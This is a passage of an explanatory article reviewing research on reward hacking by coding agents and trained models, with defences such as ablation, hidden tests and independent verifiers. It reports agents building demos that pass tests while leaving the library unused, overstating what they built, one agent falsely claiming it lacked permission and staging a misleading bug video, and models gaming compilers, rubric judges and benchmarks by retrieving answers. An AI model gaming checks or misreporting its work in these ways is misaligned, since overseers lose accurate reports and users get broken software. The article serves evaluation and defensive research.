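Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count every such gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, but an honest programmer who found the combinations too hard would also leave a gap. Adding combinations to the visible tests had mixed results. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

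### A working demo and an unused library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) made it much harder for agents to memorize answers by showing them the names of the tests and whether each one passed, but not the tests themselves.

The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to deliver a library of components for another framework, Angular, that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original code was the specification, so the agents could look up exactly how the table should behave.

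The researchers' test suite, which they call the oracle, has 222 Playwright tests of this behavior, and the original passes them all. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests run on a demo application that exists only to show the library displaying the table.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, did the task with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times each under three conditions:

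- No access: the agent never saw the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- Access with a warning: the agent could run the tests as often as it liked, but its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- Access without the warning: the instructions dropped that phrase and some other guidance.

All 18 runs used the same request for reusable parts. The researchers read the code to find where it implemented four table functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a function as dead if the library contained it but the demo used a separate copy, and as missing if the library had no working version.

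| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Dead or missing functions, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

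Without access, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. They had checked their work with unit tests, which don't click or drag anything. One agent considered testing in a headless browser but decided its unit tests covered the logic.

With access, the scores were nearly perfect in every run but one, yet 7 of the 12 libraries had at least one dead or missing function. In the worst case, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. The file passed 221 tests, and GPT-5.5 still listed standalone table parts among what it had built in its final message. In another run, it wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Such remarks suggest that passing the tests had become the goal, but they don't show whether the agents knew they were neglecting the library.

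The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that had access to the tests but never ran them. It scored 161 and its library was intact, much like the runs without access.

Access to the tests also did some good. In four of its six runs with access, Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 222 tests with a library that the demo actually used. No agent did this without access. But none of the four libraries had its own tests or the file needed to publish it as a package.

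The study covers one task and two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The effect of the warning is also uncertain, since each condition had only three runs per model and the instructions differed in other ways. Time could explain part of the difference in scores, because Claude Opus 4.7 worked for 17 to 27 minutes without access to the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with access.

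### Disabling a function to see whether the demo needs it

To confirm what they had found in the code, Ma and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling one part of a system and measuring what changes. They replaced a function in the library with one that does nothing, then reran the tests for that function.

The to-do page can illustrate the method. Suppose the user also wants `addTask` as a reusable function for other pages. Here are two versions of the code that runs when someone presses Add:

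```js
// Page 1
function onAdd() {
  tasks = addTask(tasks, box.value);
  show(tasks);
}

// Page 2
function onAdd() {
  tasks = [...tasks, { text: box.value, done: false }];
  show(tasks);
}
```

Both pages put "Buy milk" in the list, and their screenshots are identical. The evaluator now disables the function:

```js
function addTask(list, text) {
  return list;
}
```

On Page 1, pressing Add no longer does anything, so the page depends on `addTask`. On Page 2, "Buy milk" still appears, so the page has its own copy of the logic and isn't evidence that `addTask` works.

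In the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each had a run in which all 29 tests for resizing columns passed. After the researchers disabled resizing in the library, GPT-5.5's demo still passed all 29, while Claude's passed only 17. They repeated this for all 12 dead functions, which the demos did not use, and no test result changed. They also disabled three functions that the demos did use, and some tests failed each time.

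Those three controls are important because an unchanged result suggests a function is dead only if the tests are known to exercise it. Claude's demo passed 17 tests even with resizing disabled, presumably because some of them check things like whether the handle is visible. If the evaluator had used only tests of that kind, a working function would have looked dead. Ablation also can't find a function that was never written, so the researchers identified the eight missing ones by reading the code.

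A similar method can expose a faked result. If a sales dashboard shows the same total after the evaluator changes a figure in its database, the total may be hard-coded. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that work with both images and code, recommends keeping logs that allow tests with altered inputs, because a successful result doesn't prove that the agent's work caused it.

Whether Page 2 is faulty depends on the request. Someone who only wanted a to-do page has no reason to care where the logic is.

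### Evidence from the agent and evidence from the evaluator

Running the software and looking at it doesn't prevent this problem. The tests in *Building to the Test* operated the demo in a real browser, and a person who opened it would have seen a table that sorted and resized properly.

An agent can also supply misleading evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, with an early version of GPT-5, which change to a program had introduced an interface bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change. Luu asked for a video made in the project's normal test environment. The agent falsely said it lacked permission and made a video in Playwright instead, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, he found that the agent had built an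 artificial browser environment that only appeared to reproduce the bug.

This is one person's experience with an old model, and it doesn't show why the agent did it. But a judge that received the video would probably have accepted it, because the problem wasn't visible in it.

Some systems still rely on evidence of this kind. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one agent installs software for other agents to practise on and supplies screenshots, database records and other files as proof. A second agent reviews the proof without starting the software again. This saves time, but a staged screenshot could pass. *WebAnything* (2026) checks copies of websites more safely by giving a frozen version to a separate verifier, which operates the site afresh and can't edit the code. GameCraft-Bench falls between the two. The builder chooses the input, but the grader replays it and films the result.

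Even new evidence can mislead if it comes from what the application reports about itself. For example, a to-do page can display "Task saved" without saving anything. The judge's instructions in *GenXR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for extended-reality applications, therefore rank the evaluator's direct measurements above text and counters in the application, and don't let the agent's own claims establish a result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly warns verifiers about requirements that a program meets on the screen but not in storage.

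*VeriCUA* gives an example from existing applications. An agent had to record one video but recorded three, then reported success. Two other graders accepted the claim, but *VeriCUA*'s verifier counted the clips in the application's storage and rejected it.

### Models trained on a grader's scores

A model can learn during training what a check rewards, even if it never sees the check. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write web applications. In one experiment, the score depended only on a compiler and a linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes. The share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a short, valid outline filled with broken or repeated text, and the pages came out blank. Adding a judge that read the code solved this. A second judge that looked at screenshots improved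 the appearance further but wasn't essential.

Scores for appearance can also reward software that doesn't work. *WebUIProof* used a vision model to score screenshots during training, and up to two of the five points depended on how many buttons, forms and charts were visible. A page full of dead buttons could earn both points. The interaction score was the share of attempted actions that succeeded, so a page with a single working button could score 100%. Much as these rules would suggest, training on appearance alone produced attractive pages that often didn't work, while models trained only on interaction made working pages that looked very plain.

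Combining the scores gave the best balance. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 14B on ordinary interfaces:

| Training | Pages that failed to build | Accuracy on interaction tests |
|---|---|---|
| Example pages only | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| Followed by training on appearance | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| Followed by training on the combined score | 36.1% | 41.8% |

Training on appearance alone still raised accuracy by almost 13 points, perhaps mainly because more pages were built successfully. An imperfect score can therefore help train a model that starts out weak. People agreed with the grader on 85 of 100 samples from the model trained on the combined score, about as often as they did for the commercial models, so there is little sign that the training made the grader less reliable.

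The most detailed measurements come from medical and scientific answers, not software. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of the medical criteria. During training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as satisfied at first, and 65% later. An evaluator could not have predicted these rejection rates from the 82.9% agreement alone.

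With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When strong judges compared the model's answers from before and after training without the rubric, they preferred the earlier ones. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Vision models can also take a request too literally. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), a program searched for an image that a vision model would accept as an analog clock showing 4:45. It found one with "4:45" written on the clock face.

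*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) trained against visual judges and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. It used 4 to 12 questions per animation, a vote among several judges, and a different judge for the final test. People who checked the animations at several stages of training continued to agree with the judges.

### How often agents take shortcuts on benchmarks

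Most of the available rates are for a different shortcut, finding a published answer. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score fell sharply when the researchers blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access. An AI agent classified the solutions, and Jain works at Cursor, which sells a competing coding agent.

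Leaderboards have begun to check for this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a model reviews every successful attempt on Terminal-Bench, and an attempt scores zero if the agent altered the tests or copied a solution. For FrontierCode, a program first scans for signs of copying and sends doubtful cases to a model. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that scored zero for these reasons.

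Neither check is designed to find an unused library. The agents in *Building to the Test* wrote their own code and passed the tests honestly, so the checks probably would not have lowered their scores. Ma and colleagues do not establish how common the problem is with other agents and tasks.

### Defences and what they cost

Hiding the tests prevented dead and missing functions in all six runs without access, but on average those libraries lacked 24% of the tested behavior. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants a finished product, but hardly one for an evaluator, since the low score is accurate. A sensible compromise is to let the agent use some tests and keep others for the final evaluation, as Zhao and colleagues did.

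*EvilGenie* (2025) found that a model reading the agent's work was very good at recognizing clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little.

During training, a developer can't hide a rubric from the model completely, because the scores reveal something about it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It also suggests treating a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family as a warning sign. A training judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't trigger the warning.

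Fresh data in each session defeats stored answers. If the evaluator types a random phrase into the to-do page instead of "Buy milk", the page has to handle it. The evaluator must then work out the expected result each time, and should give every agent the same data so the scores are comparable. Doing this on a large scale can take a lot of hardware. Centaur, a hardware company where Luu used to work, tested its designs almost entirely with randomly generated input, running about 1,000 machines day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Fresh data wouldn't expose Page 2, however, because its copy of the logic works with any text.

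Evidence collected by the evaluator protects against staged videos and false reports, but the evaluator's tests can be wrong. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), independent checks blocked some correct programs, almost always because the tests were invalid. People therefore need to see the evidence for a reported failure before they act on it.

For a library, the evaluator can also write its own demo, which can't work unless the library does. Ma and colleagues had to do this for the six runs without access, where the agents had delivered no demo. Each demo took about 1,200 to 3,400 lines of code. An early version of one accidentally supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, which raised the score from 148 to 170 until the researchers noticed. Ablation needs much less code, but someone has to find the right function in each agent's program.

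Human spot checks are the most flexible defence. If a share q of the accepted programs has a hidden fault and a person examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of programs have a fault, checking 20 programs will find at least one case 64% of the time, and checking 60 will find one 95% of the time. These figures assume that the person checking recognizes the fault. In *Building to the Test*, someone could open every demo and find nothing wrong, but they would notice within minutes that part of the library was missing if they tried to use it in a new page.
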